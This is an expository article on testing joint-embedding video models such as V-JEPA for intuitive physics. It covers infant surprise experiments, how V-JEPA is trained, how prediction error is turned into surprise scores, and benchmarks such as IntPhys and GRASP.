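# Testing joint-embedding video models for intuitive physics and object knowledge

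## Infant surprise experiments and the idea of testing video models the same way

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a neural network that learns by predicting what is missing from its input. Meta's video version, V-JEPA, trains on unlabeled clips with large regions hidden. It predicts the features of those regions without reconstructing the missing images. Features are lists of numbers that the network computes to describe a piece of video.

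Joint-embedding video models such as V-JEPA output only numbers, so researchers can't ask them whether a ball that has rolled behind a sofa is still there, as they could ask a four-year-old or a chatbot. They have to infer what, if anything, a network has learned about physical objects from its prediction errors or its features. In a surprise test, researchers show the network a physically possible video and a matched impossible one, and check whether its prediction error is higher for the impossible one. In probing, they train a small classifier on the network's features, without changing the network, and check whether the classifier can recover a physical fact from those features.

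Developmental psychologists devised the surprise test in the 1980s for infants, who, like joint-embedding video models, cannot answer questions. They have argued ever since about what it measures.

### The principles

Intuitive physics is the everyday understanding of how objects behave, such as knowing that a cup pushed off a table will fall or that a toy under a blanket still exists. Psychologists divide it into principles that they can test one at a time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used a set of these principles to test V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. Four of the principles apply readily to objects that pass out of sight.

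| Principle | Possible event | Impossible event |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence: objects go on existing when out of sight, and do not appear or vanish | A ball rolls behind a screen. The screen drops and the ball is there. | The screen drops and nothing is there. |
| Continuity: objects move along connected paths and do not jump | A ball passes behind two separate screens and crosses the gap between them in full view. | The ball goes behind one screen and comes out from behind the other without crossing the gap. |
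| Solidity: two solid objects cannot occupy the same space or pass through each other | A ball rolls towards a wall and comes to rest against it. | The ball comes to rest on the far side of the wall. |
| Shape constancy: objects do not change shape by themselves | A cube slides behind a screen and a cube comes out. | A cube slides behind the screen and a cone comes out. |

The other principles are gravity, support, inertia and collision. Gravity means that unsupported objects fall. Support is nearly the same principle, applied to an object that is stable on a platform until something pushes it off. Inertia means that an inanimate object does not change direction by itself, and collision means that it does not stay still when a similar moving object hits it.

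Permanence and continuity are easy to confuse, since an object that jumps from one place to another has in a sense vanished and reappeared. If a ball rolls behind the left of two screens, and both screens then drop to show an empty stage, the event violates permanence. If the ball instead rolls out from behind the right screen without having appeared in the gap, the event violates continuity, because there is still one ball but it skipped part of the path between the screens.

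A second ball hidden behind the right screen could also explain the jump. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) tested whether 4-month-olds infer a second object. Infants watched a rod move behind two screens without appearing between them, and the experimenters then lowered the screens to show either one rod or two. The infants looked longer at the single rod, which suggests that they had assumed there were two. A test of continuity therefore has to rule out a second hidden object.

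Solidity also overlaps with continuity. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment by Elizabeth Spelke and three co-workers in which a screen hides the critical moment, and infants look longer when it lifts to show the ball beyond the wall. The ball may have passed through the wall or jumped to the other side without crossing the space between, and both would look the same to the infant. The categories in test sets for machines overlap too. Garrido and colleagues relabelled one benchmark's "continuity" videos as object permanence because the set-up was closer to that, so scores under the same label in two benchmarks may measure different things.

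Infants do not develop these expectations all at once. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) reviews experiments in which infants of two and a half months react when an object disappears behind one screen and reappears from behind another. Infants begin to react to an object that changes colour out of view only at about eleven and a half months. Younger infants may know that objects keep their properties but not have stored the object's colour. A failed test can therefore mean that an infant lacks the principle or that it did not store the relevant detail, and the same ambiguity applies when a network fails.

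### The drawbridge experiment

Jean Piaget, whose theory dominated the study of early development for much of the twentieth century, held that young infants do not understand that objects continue to exist when hidden. He observed that infants under about nine months do not try to retrieve an attractive toy covered with a cloth, although they can lift cloths and grasp toys. Critics replied that these infants might lack only the ability to perform the two actions in sequence. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) avoided this problem by measuring how long infants looked, which did not require them to use their hands.

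Twenty-one infants, on average five months and twelve days old, sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. A wooden screen, hinged like a drawbridge, lay on the stage floor. The experiment began with habituation, which means showing an infant the same event repeatedly until their interest drops. In this event, the screen swung through 180 degrees and back, with nothing in its way. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, or after two minutes of looking. Trials continued until looking time over three consecutive trials had fallen to half its initial level, which took about seven trials.

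Then the experimenters placed a bright yellow box behind the screen, let the infant see it, and alternated two test events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen rose, hid the box and kept going to 180 degrees, through the space where the box stood, before swinging back to reveal the box intact. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror. At 120 degrees they switched the lights so that the infant saw the reflection of a second, identical stage without a box. They had made the same switch during habituation, so the slight flicker was already familiar.

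Infants who take no account of the hidden box should look longer at the shorter swing, because the full swing is already familiar. Infants who understand that the box is still there should look longer at the full swing, because it is impossible with the box in the way. The infants looked longer at the full swing, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (F(1,83) = 13.66, p = 0.0004). It held on all three pairs of test trials, whichever event came first.

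To check whether infants simply prefer watching a full swing, Baillargeon and colleagues tested 22 more infants with the box off to one side, where neither swing could hit it. Overall, these infants showed no preference (F(1,88) = 0.67), but those who saw the full swing first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials.

An infant has reason to find the full swing odd only if it believes both that the box is still there and that solid things block each other. Success is therefore evidence for both beliefs, but if the infants had failed, nobody could have said which belief was missing. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, later tested younger infants and found the effect at four and a half months, and at three and a half months among those who habituated quickly.

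### What longer looking means

The best-worked-out rival reading comes from Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*. Infants often prefer what is familiar while they are still taking it in, and what is new once they have finished. Bogartz and colleagues wrote this down as a sum. Looking time starts from a general level L. Add CS if the swing differs from the one shown in habituation, and subtract CS if it is the same. Do likewise with CB for the presence of the block. Finally, add P if the event is impossible and subtract P if it is possible. A negative CS or CB stands for a preference for the familiar. For the 1985 experiment, with its habituation to a plain full swing, this gives:

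- impossible event: L − CS + CB + P
- possible event: L + CS + CB − P

The difference is 2P − 2CS. It is positive if impossibility itself holds the infant's attention (P above zero), but also if P is zero and CS is negative because the infants are not yet tired of watching the full swing. The two test events of 1985 alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

Bogartz and colleagues habituated three groups of twelve infants to three different events, then showed every infant four events so that they could estimate the effects of novelty, familiarity and impossibility separately. They found that novelty and familiarity explained the looking times and that impossibility added nothing. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had seen fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as the account predicts.

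Margoni and colleagues reply mainly with control conditions. If infants still preferred the familiar full swing, they should also have looked longer at it when the box stood to one side. Overall they did not, though the first pair of trials gives the critics some support. Margoni and colleagues also point to the 3½-month-olds. The infants who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, whereas a familiarity preference should be strongest in infants who had not fully habituated to the swing. Some experiments also use no habituation. Infants of four and a half months looked longer when a hand released a box in midair and the box stayed put than when the hand released it on a platform. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box.

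Other critics suspect that infants respond to some visual detail of the display. In one experiment, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a high window and failed to appear in it. Infants looked longer at this than at the same event with a rabbit too short to show in the window. Critics suggest that infants watched only the strip of screen level with the rabbit's face, which the window interrupted only when the rabbit was tall. Margoni and colleagues find this far-fetched, because infants would have to notice the window in one trial and miss it in the next. Renée Baillargeon co-authored both the original experiment and this defence, and the three reviewers acknowledge that they are not neutral.

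More independent evidence comes from *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at an unexpected event than at an expected one, and about 1.7 seconds longer at an expected but visually new event than at the last habituation event. The two effects were similar in size, but habituation strengthened only the response to visual novelty, while age weakened only the response to unexpected events. In the studies of unexpected events, one test found signs of publication bias and another found none. The pooled studies do not include the drawbridge experiment, so they cannot settle that case, but they make it hard to argue that visual novelty alone explains how long infants look in such experiments. Researchers still disagree about the method.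 Paulus (2022) argues that psychologists should stop using it, and Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it.

Part of this debate does not apply to a frozen network, whose weights stay fixed during the test. The network does not habituate or tire, and seeing one video does not change how it processes the next. The concern about visual detail still fully applies, because an impossible video may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to objects.

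Two cautions from Margoni and colleagues also apply to video models. First, the infant test shows only whether infants are surprised, so a looking difference twice as large does not mean a violation is twice as surprising. Second, an expectation can be wrong even if infants are surprised when it is violated. For example, infants of seven and a half months look longer when a box balances on the middle third of its base, which is possible but breaks the rule of thumb they have at that age.

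### From infants to machines

In 2018 two research groups proposed infant experiments as a benchmark for artificial intelligence. A year later Smith, Mei and colleagues presented ADEPT, a system with a built-in notion of an object, in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*. Its perception module divides each frame into objects and describes each one roughly, as a thin slab or an ellipsoid with a position and a velocity. A physics engine then simulates where the objects could go next. ADEPT keeps many such guesses at once, including for objects behind a screen, and gives more weight to those that fit the next frame. Its surprise at any moment is the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to what then appeared, and a video's score is the highest surprise reached during it.

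Smith and colleagues tested ADEPT on eight scenarios, most of them adapted from infant studies. One is the drawbridge, and another shows an object jumping between two screens, which then both fall to reveal a single object, ruling out a hidden second one. ADEPT distinguished violations from matched controls above chance in all eight scenarios, at rates similar to those of human adults. None of the comparison networks without explicit object representations did this.

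PLATO, which DeepMind researchers presented in 2022, did not use a ready-made physics engine. It learned how things move from 300,000 simulated clips, but the researchers supplied masks marking which pixels belonged to which object and tracked each object from frame to frame. PLATO compressed every object into a short code and predicted the codes for the next frame. For the test, the researchers made the impossible clips by splicing together frames from possible ones, so that no single frame showed which clips were impossible. PLATO did better than chance on all five principles tested, with accuracies between about 66% and 89%. Versions that compressed the whole scene into one code beat chance on two at most.

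Both results fit the core-knowledge hypothesis, which holds that humans have innate or very early systems, old in evolutionary terms, that specialise in representing things such as objects, space, number and agents. The hypothesis continues a dispute between nativists and empiricists that, as Spelke (1998) notes, is more than two thousand years old. ADEPT and PLATO cannot settle this dispute, because their designers built the notion of objects into them. But if a network without built-in object knowledge learns the same expectations from ordinary video, then such knowledge is not necessary for learning them. Garrido and colleagues draw this conclusion from V-JEPA, which identified impossible videos well above chance on several of the principles.

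V-JEPA shows that one kind of learner can do without built-in representations of objects, but this leaves open whether infants do. The model learned from internet video, much of it tutorials on things like cooking, which is very different from what a ten-week-old has seen. Garrido and colleagues suggest training on video that resembles what infants see. It also matters whether the network's prediction errors reflect expectations about objects.

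Garrido and colleagues compared three kinds of model to find out what in V-JEPA's training makes the difference. If the last second of a clip of a red ball rolling towards a box is hidden, a feature predictor such as V-JEPA outputs a numerical description of that second, in a code it has learned. The code can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact grain of the carpet. A pixel predictor has to output the picture itself, patch by patch, including such details. They tested VideoMAEv2, a pixel predictor whose training otherwise resembles V-JEPA's. The third kind, a multimodal language model, learns mainly from text but also accepts video, and outputs words. They tested two from 2024, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

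Researchers can give the feature predictor and the pixel predictor the same test, because each produces a prediction that can be compared with what the video shows next. The language models produce no such prediction, so Garrido and colleagues showed them both videos in a pair, told them that exactly one broke the laws of physics, and asked which one. In this different task, a language model may answer wrongly because it cannot predict how an object will behave, but also because it misinterpreted the video or confused the two clips.

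## How V-JEPA learns to predict hidden parts of a video

Researchers treat V-JEPA's prediction error as surprise, and its training reduces almost the same quantity, so what a surprise test can show depends on how that training works. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) introduced the model mainly as a way to learn features for recognising actions and objects. The model is trained without any explicit information about physics, or even about objects.

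### One clip, step by step

V-JEPA takes 16 frames from a training video, using every fourth frame, so the clip covers about two seconds at 30 frames per second. Each frame is 224 by 224 pixels. The model cuts the clip into tubelets, which are blocks of 16 by 16 pixels lasting two frames. This gives 14 rows, 14 columns and 8 time steps, for a total of 1,568 tubelets. A learned filter turns the 1,536 colour values in each tubelet into a list of numbers, called a token, and the model adds a code for the tubelet's position in space and time.

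A mask then removes about 90% of the tokens, leaving roughly 160. The encoder, which turns video into features, receives only these. It is a transformer, a kind of network in which the output for each token can draw on all the other tokens. In the smaller of the 2024 models, the encoder produces 1,024 numbers for each visible token.

The predictor, a narrower transformer with 12 layers, predicts the features of the missing tubelets. It receives the encoder's output and one mask token for each hidden position. A mask token encodes a tubelet's position but not its content, so if the ball is in the hidden part of the floor, the predictor has to infer that from the visible part.

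A second network, the target encoder, produces the features that V-JEPA learns to predict. It processes the whole clip with nothing hidden, and the model keeps its features for the hidden positions, so the features for a tubelet on the ball can also reflect the ball's path or the room around it. A large prediction error at one position therefore does not prove that the unexpected event happened there.

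### The loss and the target encoder

Training compares the two sets of features. If M tubelets are hidden, ŝₖ is the prediction for tubelet k and sₖ is the target, the loss is

Loss = (1/M) × Σₖ ‖ŝₖ − sₖ‖₁

The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. If the features had only three numbers, a prediction of (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) and a target of (0.0, 1.5, −0.5) would be 0.2 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.7 apart. Bardes and colleagues chose L1 over the more common squared error because they found training more stable with it.

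After each batch of clips, training adjusts the weights of the encoder and the predictor to reduce this loss. It does not adjust the target encoder in the same way. The target encoder starts as a copy of the encoder and then follows it slowly, by a rule that Garrido and colleagues write out:

new target weights = α × old target weights + (1 − α) × current encoder weights

This is an exponential moving average. At the start α is 0.998, so the target encoder moves 0.2% of the way towards the encoder at each step. α rises to about 0.9996 when training stops after 90,000 steps, so the target encoder changes more and more slowly.

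### Why the features do not become constant

A network that produces its own targets can reach zero loss with useless features. If the encoder gave the same features for every tubelet of every video, the target encoder would soon do so too, and the predictor would always be right. Researchers call this collapse. A pixel predictor does not face this problem because its targets are the pixels themselves, which do not depend on its weights.

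V-JEPA's main protection is a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the target as fixed. The loss can then move the prediction towards the target, but not the target towards the prediction. The target changes only through the slow average.

Bardes and colleagues adapt an argument from earlier work on images to explain why this might be enough. Suppose the predictor makes the best possible predictions from the visible features. Under an L1 loss, it predicts the median of the values the target might take, and the remaining loss measures how far the target typically lies from that median. The encoder can then reduce the loss only by extracting more information from the visible tubelets, which narrows the range of possible targets. Constant features would contain none of this information. The target encoder changes slowly, which is supposed to give the predictor time to stay close to optimal.

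This argument is a hypothesis about training, not a proof. It treats features as single numbers and ignores the positions of the masks, and constant features would still give a loss of zero if training reached them. Garrido and colleagues plan their training schedule for 112,500 steps but stop at 90,000, because the learning rate becomes so small in the last stretch that both encoders would partly collapse.

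Some other joint-embedding models rule out collapse explicitly. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a model for robot control whose features must follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. Constant features have zero variance, so they violate this constraint.

### What the masks hide

The standard method, block masking, hides randomly chosen rectangles at the same place in all 16 frames. Every clip gets two masks, one made of eight blocks that each cover about 15% of the frame and one made of two blocks that each cover about 70%. The blocks may overlap. They last for the whole clip because neighbouring frames are so alike that the predictor could otherwise fill in a hidden block from the frame before.

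Block masking leaves part of the scene visible at every moment. When the ball rolls into the hidden part of the floor, the floor around it is still visible to the predictor at that instant, and perhaps so is the place where the ball comes out again. Xie and Alanwar (2026) suggest in *Tracking Is Not Permanence* that a predictor can work from these surroundings and has less need to carry information forward from the past, which may be why V-JEPA 2 keeps so little information about an object that has gone out of sight.

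Garrido and colleagues also trained models with two other masks. Causal block masking hides the same kind of blocks, plus everything in the last 4 of the 16 frames. Random masking hides 90% of the tubelets, scattered through the clip. Predicting the hidden tubelets is easier than it sounds, because a tubelet in the interior of the clip has 26 neighbours in space and time. If each neighbour has a 10% chance of being visible, the chance that at least one is visible is about 94%.

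The choice of mask matters a great deal for recognising actions. Bardes and colleagues trained models with different masks and probed the features of each on Something-Something v2, a set of short clips of people doing things such as throwing or uncovering an object. Block masking gave an accuracy of 67.4%. Hiding the last four frames as well reduced it to 63.6%, and hiding everything after the sixth frame reduced it to 49.8%. Scattered masks did worst, at 46.4%. These masks hid the same scattered positions throughout the clip, so they differ from Garrido and colleagues' random masks. The choice of mask made much less difference on surprise tests.

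### Predicting the future without having practised it

During training with block masks, the predictor never has to infer later frames from earlier ones alone, but in the surprise test it does. Researchers give the encoder the first few frames, place mask tokens at every position in the frames that follow, and compare the predictions with what the video then shows. The predictor can process this mask, although it was not trained on any like it, because a mask is only a list of positions.

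A good result is more impressive than it would be for a model trained to forecast, but a bad result is harder to interpret, since the model may lack the physical expectation or may just handle an unfamiliar mask badly. Causal block masking offers a partial check because it trains the model to predict the end of a clip. Garrido and colleagues found that it did no better on the surprise test than ordinary block masking, so the unfamiliar mask is probably not the main obstacle.

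### What features can leave out

Unlike a pixel predictor, V-JEPA can leave out unpredictable details such as the grain of a carpet. Its encoder learns to extract whatever helps predict the hidden part of the video. The target encoder is a slowly updated copy of that encoder, so the targets also come to emphasise what is predictable.

However, nobody specifies which details the features should leave out. If they leave out the colour of a small ball, the prediction error will hardly rise when the ball changes colour behind a screen, so V-JEPA may fail to detect the change for the same reason as an infant who has not stored the colour.

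To test how the choice of target matters, Bardes and colleagues trained the same network on the same videos and masks, once to predict features and once to predict pixels. With the networks frozen, the feature predictor recognised everyday activities in the Kinetics-400 collection more accurately (73.7% against 68.6%). On Something-Something v2, where movement matters more than appearance, the two were practically equal at 66.2% and 66.0%. Predicting features therefore did not by itself improve the information about motion that a classifier could recover from the network.

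To make the predictions visible, they also trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to turn V-JEPA's predicted features into pixels without access to the visible part of the clip. They generated several versions from each prediction. Whatever the versions share must come from the prediction, while the rest can come from the generator. Objects varied in position between versions but moved consistently, and in some versions an object stayed the same after something had partly covered it. These are a few selected examples, and a partly covered object is an easier case than a fully hidden one.

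### Why a prediction of "absent" can hide a real chance of "present"

The L1 loss has a side effect that matters for any test with hidden objects. Suppose a single feature is 1 if an object is present behind a screen and 0 if it is absent, and the visible evidence makes its presence 40% likely. For a prediction g between 0 and 1, the expected L1 error is

0.4 × (1 − g) + 0.6 × g = 0.4 + 0.2g

If a hidden object has a 40% chance of being present, and the model predicts a number g between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), the expected L1 loss is 0.4 × (1 − g) + 0.6 × g. This is smallest at g = 0, so the best prediction is "absent". The expected squared error is 0.4 × (1 − g)² + 0.6 × g², which is smallest at g = 0.4, the actual probability. Under L1, probabilities of 1% and 49% both give a best prediction of 0, and anything above 50% gives 1. A prediction of "absent" therefore doesn't necessarily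 mean that the model's estimated probability of the object being there is zero.

Uncertainty about position makes this worse. If a ball is certainly behind the screen but equally likely to be in any of four places, the probability at each place is 25%, so the best L1 prediction is "absent" at all four.

Real features are less tidy than this because V-JEPA describes each tubelet with about a thousand numbers, and no single number has to represent the presence of an object. The best L1 prediction takes the median of each number separately, and the result may match neither a scene with the ball nor one without it. The trained predictor also only approximates this best prediction. A prediction that is closer to "absent" overall can therefore still contain traces of an unlikely object. For this reason, when Xie and Alanwar compare V-JEPA 2's prediction for a hidden region with the features of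 both outcomes, they report which outcome is closer and by how much.

### From V-JEPA to V-JEPA 2.1

Meta's researchers have published three generations of the model.

| Model | Training data | Encoder parameters | Training clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA (April 2024) | About 2 million videos | 300 million and 630 million | 16 frames, about 2 to 3 seconds |
| V-JEPA 2 (June 2025) | About 21 million videos, over 1 million hours in all, and 1 million images | 300 million to 1 billion | 16 frames (4 seconds), then 64 frames (16 seconds) |
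| V-JEPA 2.1 (March 2026) | About 21 million videos and 142 million images | 80 million to 2 billion | 16 frames, then 64 frames |

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) lists 300 million parameters for the smaller 2024 encoder, whereas the 2024 paper lists 200 million. For their main experiments, Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA with a different way of encoding position and with clips of up to three seconds, so their models differ slightly from the originals.

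V-JEPA 2 keeps its predecessor's loss and block masks, which still last for the whole clip. Assran and colleagues fixed α at 0.99925 and used the longer clips only for the final 12,000 steps, since using them throughout would have taken far more computing time. A 64-frame clip at 256 by 256 pixels yields 8,192 tokens, over five times as many as in the 2024 model. The predictor stayed small, at 22 million parameters, even though the encoder has a billion. Assran and colleagues also trained a separate predictor that accounts for a robot's actions, for use in planning.

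About a quarter of the samples in V-JEPA 2's training were still images, each repeated to make a 16-frame video with no motion. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) consider this a mistake because it leads the model to treat every photograph as a motionless video, so they process images separately.

Their larger change is to the loss. In the earlier models, the loss covers only the hidden tubelets, so the features of a visible tubelet don't have to describe that tubelet, and the encoder can use them to store information about the whole scene. Mur-Labadia and colleagues suspected that this was why simple classifiers recovered so little local detail from V-JEPA 2. They added a second term to the loss that compares predictions with targets at the visible positions. This term weights each visible tubelet in proportion to 1/√d, where d is its distance to the nearest hidden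 one, so a tubelet four steps away counts half as much as one right beside the mask.

The test used a linear classifier on the frozen features to label every pixel of a photograph by the kind of thing it belongs to. The new term raised the score, which measures the overlap between labelled and true regions, from 22.2 to 33.8 out of 100. It also reduced action recognition accuracy on Something-Something v2 from 72.8% to 62.5%, possibly because the model could now do well at visible positions by copying its input. Applying the loss at several depths of the encoder as well as at its output brought that accuracy back to 72.1% and raised the labelling score to 38.6. If a probe fails to find an object's location in V-JEPA 2, the cause may therefore be how this model stores local detail, which a change in the loss can alter.

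V-JEPA 2.1 appears to be the latest V-JEPA model. *V-JEPA Policy*, a robotics paper from September 2026, traces the family up to 2.1 and lists no successor. Much of the research on what these networks represent still uses V-JEPA 2, including Xie and Alanwar's experiments from October 2026 and *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* from November 2026.

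## How prediction error becomes a surprise score

V-JEPA's prediction error for a whole video is a number, such as 0.57, that isn't enough on its own to tell whether the video shows something impossible. A cluttered scene may produce a high error even when nothing strange happens. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, proposed using such errors only to compare possible videos with closely matched impossible ones. They liken the test to unit testing in software. It checks one principle at a time, and a system that passes may still be unable to use what it has learned.

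### From one window to a whole video

V-JEPA can process only a few seconds of video at once, so Garrido and colleagues slide a window along the video and compute an error at each position. On the IntPhys videos they keep every second frame, which leaves 7.5 frames per second, and use a window of 16 frames, or about 2.1 seconds. For each window:

1. The encoder turns the first C frames, called the context, into features.
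2. The predictor predicts the features of the next M frames.
3. The target encoder processes all C + M frames, and the researchers keep its features for the last M.
4. The L1 distance between the predicted features and the target encoder's features is the surprise for that window.

With f for the encoder, p for the predictor and g for the target encoder, the surprise of the window that starts at frame t is

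S(t) = ‖p(f(first C frames)) − g(all C + M frames, last M kept)‖₁

The window then moves on by two frames. If the video yields W windows, there are two common ways to combine them into one score:

Mean surprise = (1/W) × Σₜ S(t)

Maximum surprise = the largest S(t) in the video

If the context is two frames long, the predictor has to fill in 14 frames. At V-JEPA's usual resolution, those frames make up seven time steps of 196 tubelets each, or 1,372 tubelets. A ball that covers four tubelets at each step accounts for 2% of them. Even if the ball vanishes, most of the score comes from the rest of the scene, so the scores of possible and impossible videos differ only slightly.

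The window also limits how long an object can stay out of sight in a test. V-JEPA can detect that a ball is missing only if the ball appears in the window's context and the empty stage appears in the predicted part. At the IntPhys settings, no window includes both views if they are more than about two seconds apart. A window that starts when the ball is already behind the screen contains no evidence of the ball, so the ball's return, which is physically possible, may cause a larger error than its absence.

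### The minimum over context lengths

On IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues avoid having to choose a context length. For each starting frame they compute the surprise with several contexts, from 2 to 10 frames in a 16-frame window, and keep the lowest value:

Sₘᵢₙ(t) = the smallest S(t) over C = 2, 4, 6, 8, 10

This rule is meant to remove spikes in error that possible events cause. If a ball rolls into view at the fifth frame of a window, a context of two or four frames ends before the ball appears, and the error is high. A context of six frames includes the ball, so the error is lower, and the rule keeps that lower value.

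The rule treats impossible events the same way, though. If a ball has vanished by the seventh frame, a context of eight frames already includes the empty stage, and the low error that follows replaces the high errors from shorter contexts. Only a violation after the tenth frame of a window falls outside every context. The rule isn't guaranteed to remove more harmless spikes than spikes that signal a violation, so its value depends on how well it works in practice.

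### Why the videos come in sets of four

An impossible video may be harder to predict for a reason unrelated to physics, such as showing more objects. Riochet and colleagues control for this by building each scene in four versions. In the scenes that test object permanence, a screen rises in front of one or two objects, hides them completely and then comes down.

| Video | Before the screen rises | After it comes down | Verdict |
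|---|---|---|---|
| A | One object | One object | Possible |
| B | Two objects | Two objects | Possible |
| C | One object | Two objects | Impossible |
| D | Two objects | One object | Impossible |

Each beginning and each ending appears in one possible video and one impossible video, so the possible and impossible videos contain exactly the same frames in different combinations.

We can model a video's surprise as the difficulty of its beginning (b₁ for one object, b₂ for two), plus the difficulty of its ending (e₁ or e₂), plus an extra amount v if the event is impossible.

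- A and B together: b₁ + e₁ + b₂ + e₂
- C and D together: b₁ + e₂ + b₂ + e₁ + 2v

Within a matched set, the total surprise for the impossible videos and the total for the possible ones differ by 2v, where v is the surprise added by each physical violation. Visual difficulty contributes equally to both totals, so it cancels. Riochet and colleagues' relative error compares these totals, so a model gets a set right whenever v is above zero.

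Pairwise accuracy, which Garrido and colleagues report, is stricter. It is the share of matched pairs in which the impossible video gets the higher surprise score, so chance is 50%. C exceeds A by v + e₂ − e₁, while D exceeds B by v + e₁ − e₂. If two objects are so much harder to predict than one that e₂ − e₁ is larger than v, the model gets the first pair right and the second wrong. This difference in difficulty cannot raise accuracy above chance, but it can hide a small v.

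The algebra assumes that the beginning and ending of a video contribute separately to the surprise score. A model that predicts the stage will look the same before and after the screen hides it would pass the test above without representing objects. That shortcut works less well when things move, so IntPhys also includes scenes with moving objects. In the hardest of these, the impossible video shows an object appearing from nowhere and later vanishing. The second violation reverses the first, so the beginning and end of the video match.

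Each principle has 18 types of scene. The change happens either in plain view or behind a screen, with one of three levels of motion and one of three numbers of objects.

### Four benchmarks

Researchers have run surprise tests on V-JEPA with four main sets of videos: IntPhys, InfLevel-lab (2022), GRASP (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) and IntPhys 2 (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025).

| Benchmark | Videos | Images | Principles |
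|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 360 with public labels; 10,800 in a private test set | Simple computer graphics | Object permanence, shape constancy, continuity |
| GRASP | 4,096 | Simple computer graphics | Object permanence, continuity, solidity, unchangeableness, gravity, support, collision, inertia |
| InfLevel-lab | About 4,000 | Real film | Object permanence (originally labelled continuity), solidity, gravity |
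| IntPhys 2 | 1,416 | Photorealistic computer graphics | Object permanence, immutability, continuity, solidity |

"Unchangeableness" and "immutability" both mean that an object keeps properties such as its shape.

IntPhys has the tightest control because it stores every frame as a separate image, so video compression cannot add stray differences between matched videos. It does not test solidity, so a high score is no evidence about it. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) wrongly lists the second and third groups of videos as continuity and solidity. Riochet and colleagues define them as shape constancy and continuity, and *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) describes them correctly. Bordes and colleagues criticise the plain scenes and wall-like screens, which they consider so artificial that even people did worse because of them.

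GRASP covers more principles, with 16 tests adapted from psychology. Each test has 128 plausible and 128 implausible ten-second videos. Jassim and colleagues count some tests under two principles. For example, the test in which a ball ends up beyond a barrier counts under both solidity and continuity. They designed GRASP for language models that judge one video at a time, and its plausible and implausible videos match less closely than those in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues found that untrained networks could score well on some GRASP tests by picking up accidental cues.

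InfLevel-lab is the only one of the four that uses real footage, and the videos in each pair visibly differ only in lighting. Its weakness is that the solidity and gravity tests depend on a separate opening clip, which shows a feature of the container that can't be seen in the main event, such as whether a cup has a bottom. Nobody could tell what should happen without this clip, and the models Garrido and colleagues tested cannot carry information over from it.

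Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as if every container were intact. This raised scores, but it also raised them for untrained networks. In the gravity videos now labelled impossible, the object falls through the cup and bounces on the table, while in the possible ones nothing moves after the drop. A bouncing object is harder to predict whatever a model has learned about cups, so the possible and impossible videos are no longer matched.

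IntPhys 2 also uses sets of four videos, with settings such as a desert or a parking garage. One set tests solidity by showing a ball rolling down a path that may or may not have a brick on it. The ball can roll straight on if the path is clear or change course if the brick is there, and the other two combinations are impossible. In some scenes the camera moves behind a wall and back, which hides the object without a moving screen. The main set has 1,012 videos, and a held-out set of 344 has no public labels. Another 60 videos show five scenes in three renderings each, so researchers can check whether a drifting cloud or compression noise changes a model's result.

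Bordes and colleagues compared how long objects stay hidden in all four benchmarks and found the longest periods in IntPhys 2. V-JEPA did best with 16 frames at 6 frames per second, a window of under three seconds, which they say is too short to solve most IntPhys 2 videos. A low score on that benchmark may therefore reflect a lack of memory, a lack of physical expectations, or both.

### Pairs and single videos

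V-JEPA's scores for object permanence on IntPhys show how much the matched partner helps. Across 60 pairs, the mean surprise of the impossible video exceeds that of its partner by 0.0078 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0063. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share above zero is

Φ(0.0078 / 0.0063) = Φ(1.24) ≈ 0.89

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. By this estimate, the impossible video gets the higher score in about 89% of pairs.

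Single-video classification labels each video as possible or impossible without comparing it with its partner. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each threshold on the surprise score, the curve plots the share of impossible videos above it against the share of possible videos above it. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen impossible video scores higher than a randomly chosen possible video, from any scene. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

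The permanence scores spread by 0.012 among impossible videos and by 0.0157 among possible ones, which is more than the average effect of the violation. Under the same normal approximation, the AUROC is

Φ(0.0078 / √(0.012² + 0.0157²)) = Φ(0.39) ≈ 0.65

These numbers imply a correlation of about 0.93 between the scores of the two videos in a pair. Scenes differ greatly in difficulty, but the two videos in a pair are almost equally difficult, so subtracting one score from the other removes nearly all of the variation due to difficulty. Scores for single videos still include that variation.

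Garrido and colleagues also report errors on the private test set, where each principle has 3,600 videos. For the larger of their two V-JEPA models on object permanence, they found:

| Test-set error | Mean surprise | Maximum surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Matched videos | 0.28% | 4.4% |
| Single videos (1 − AUROC) | 38.3% | 19.2% |

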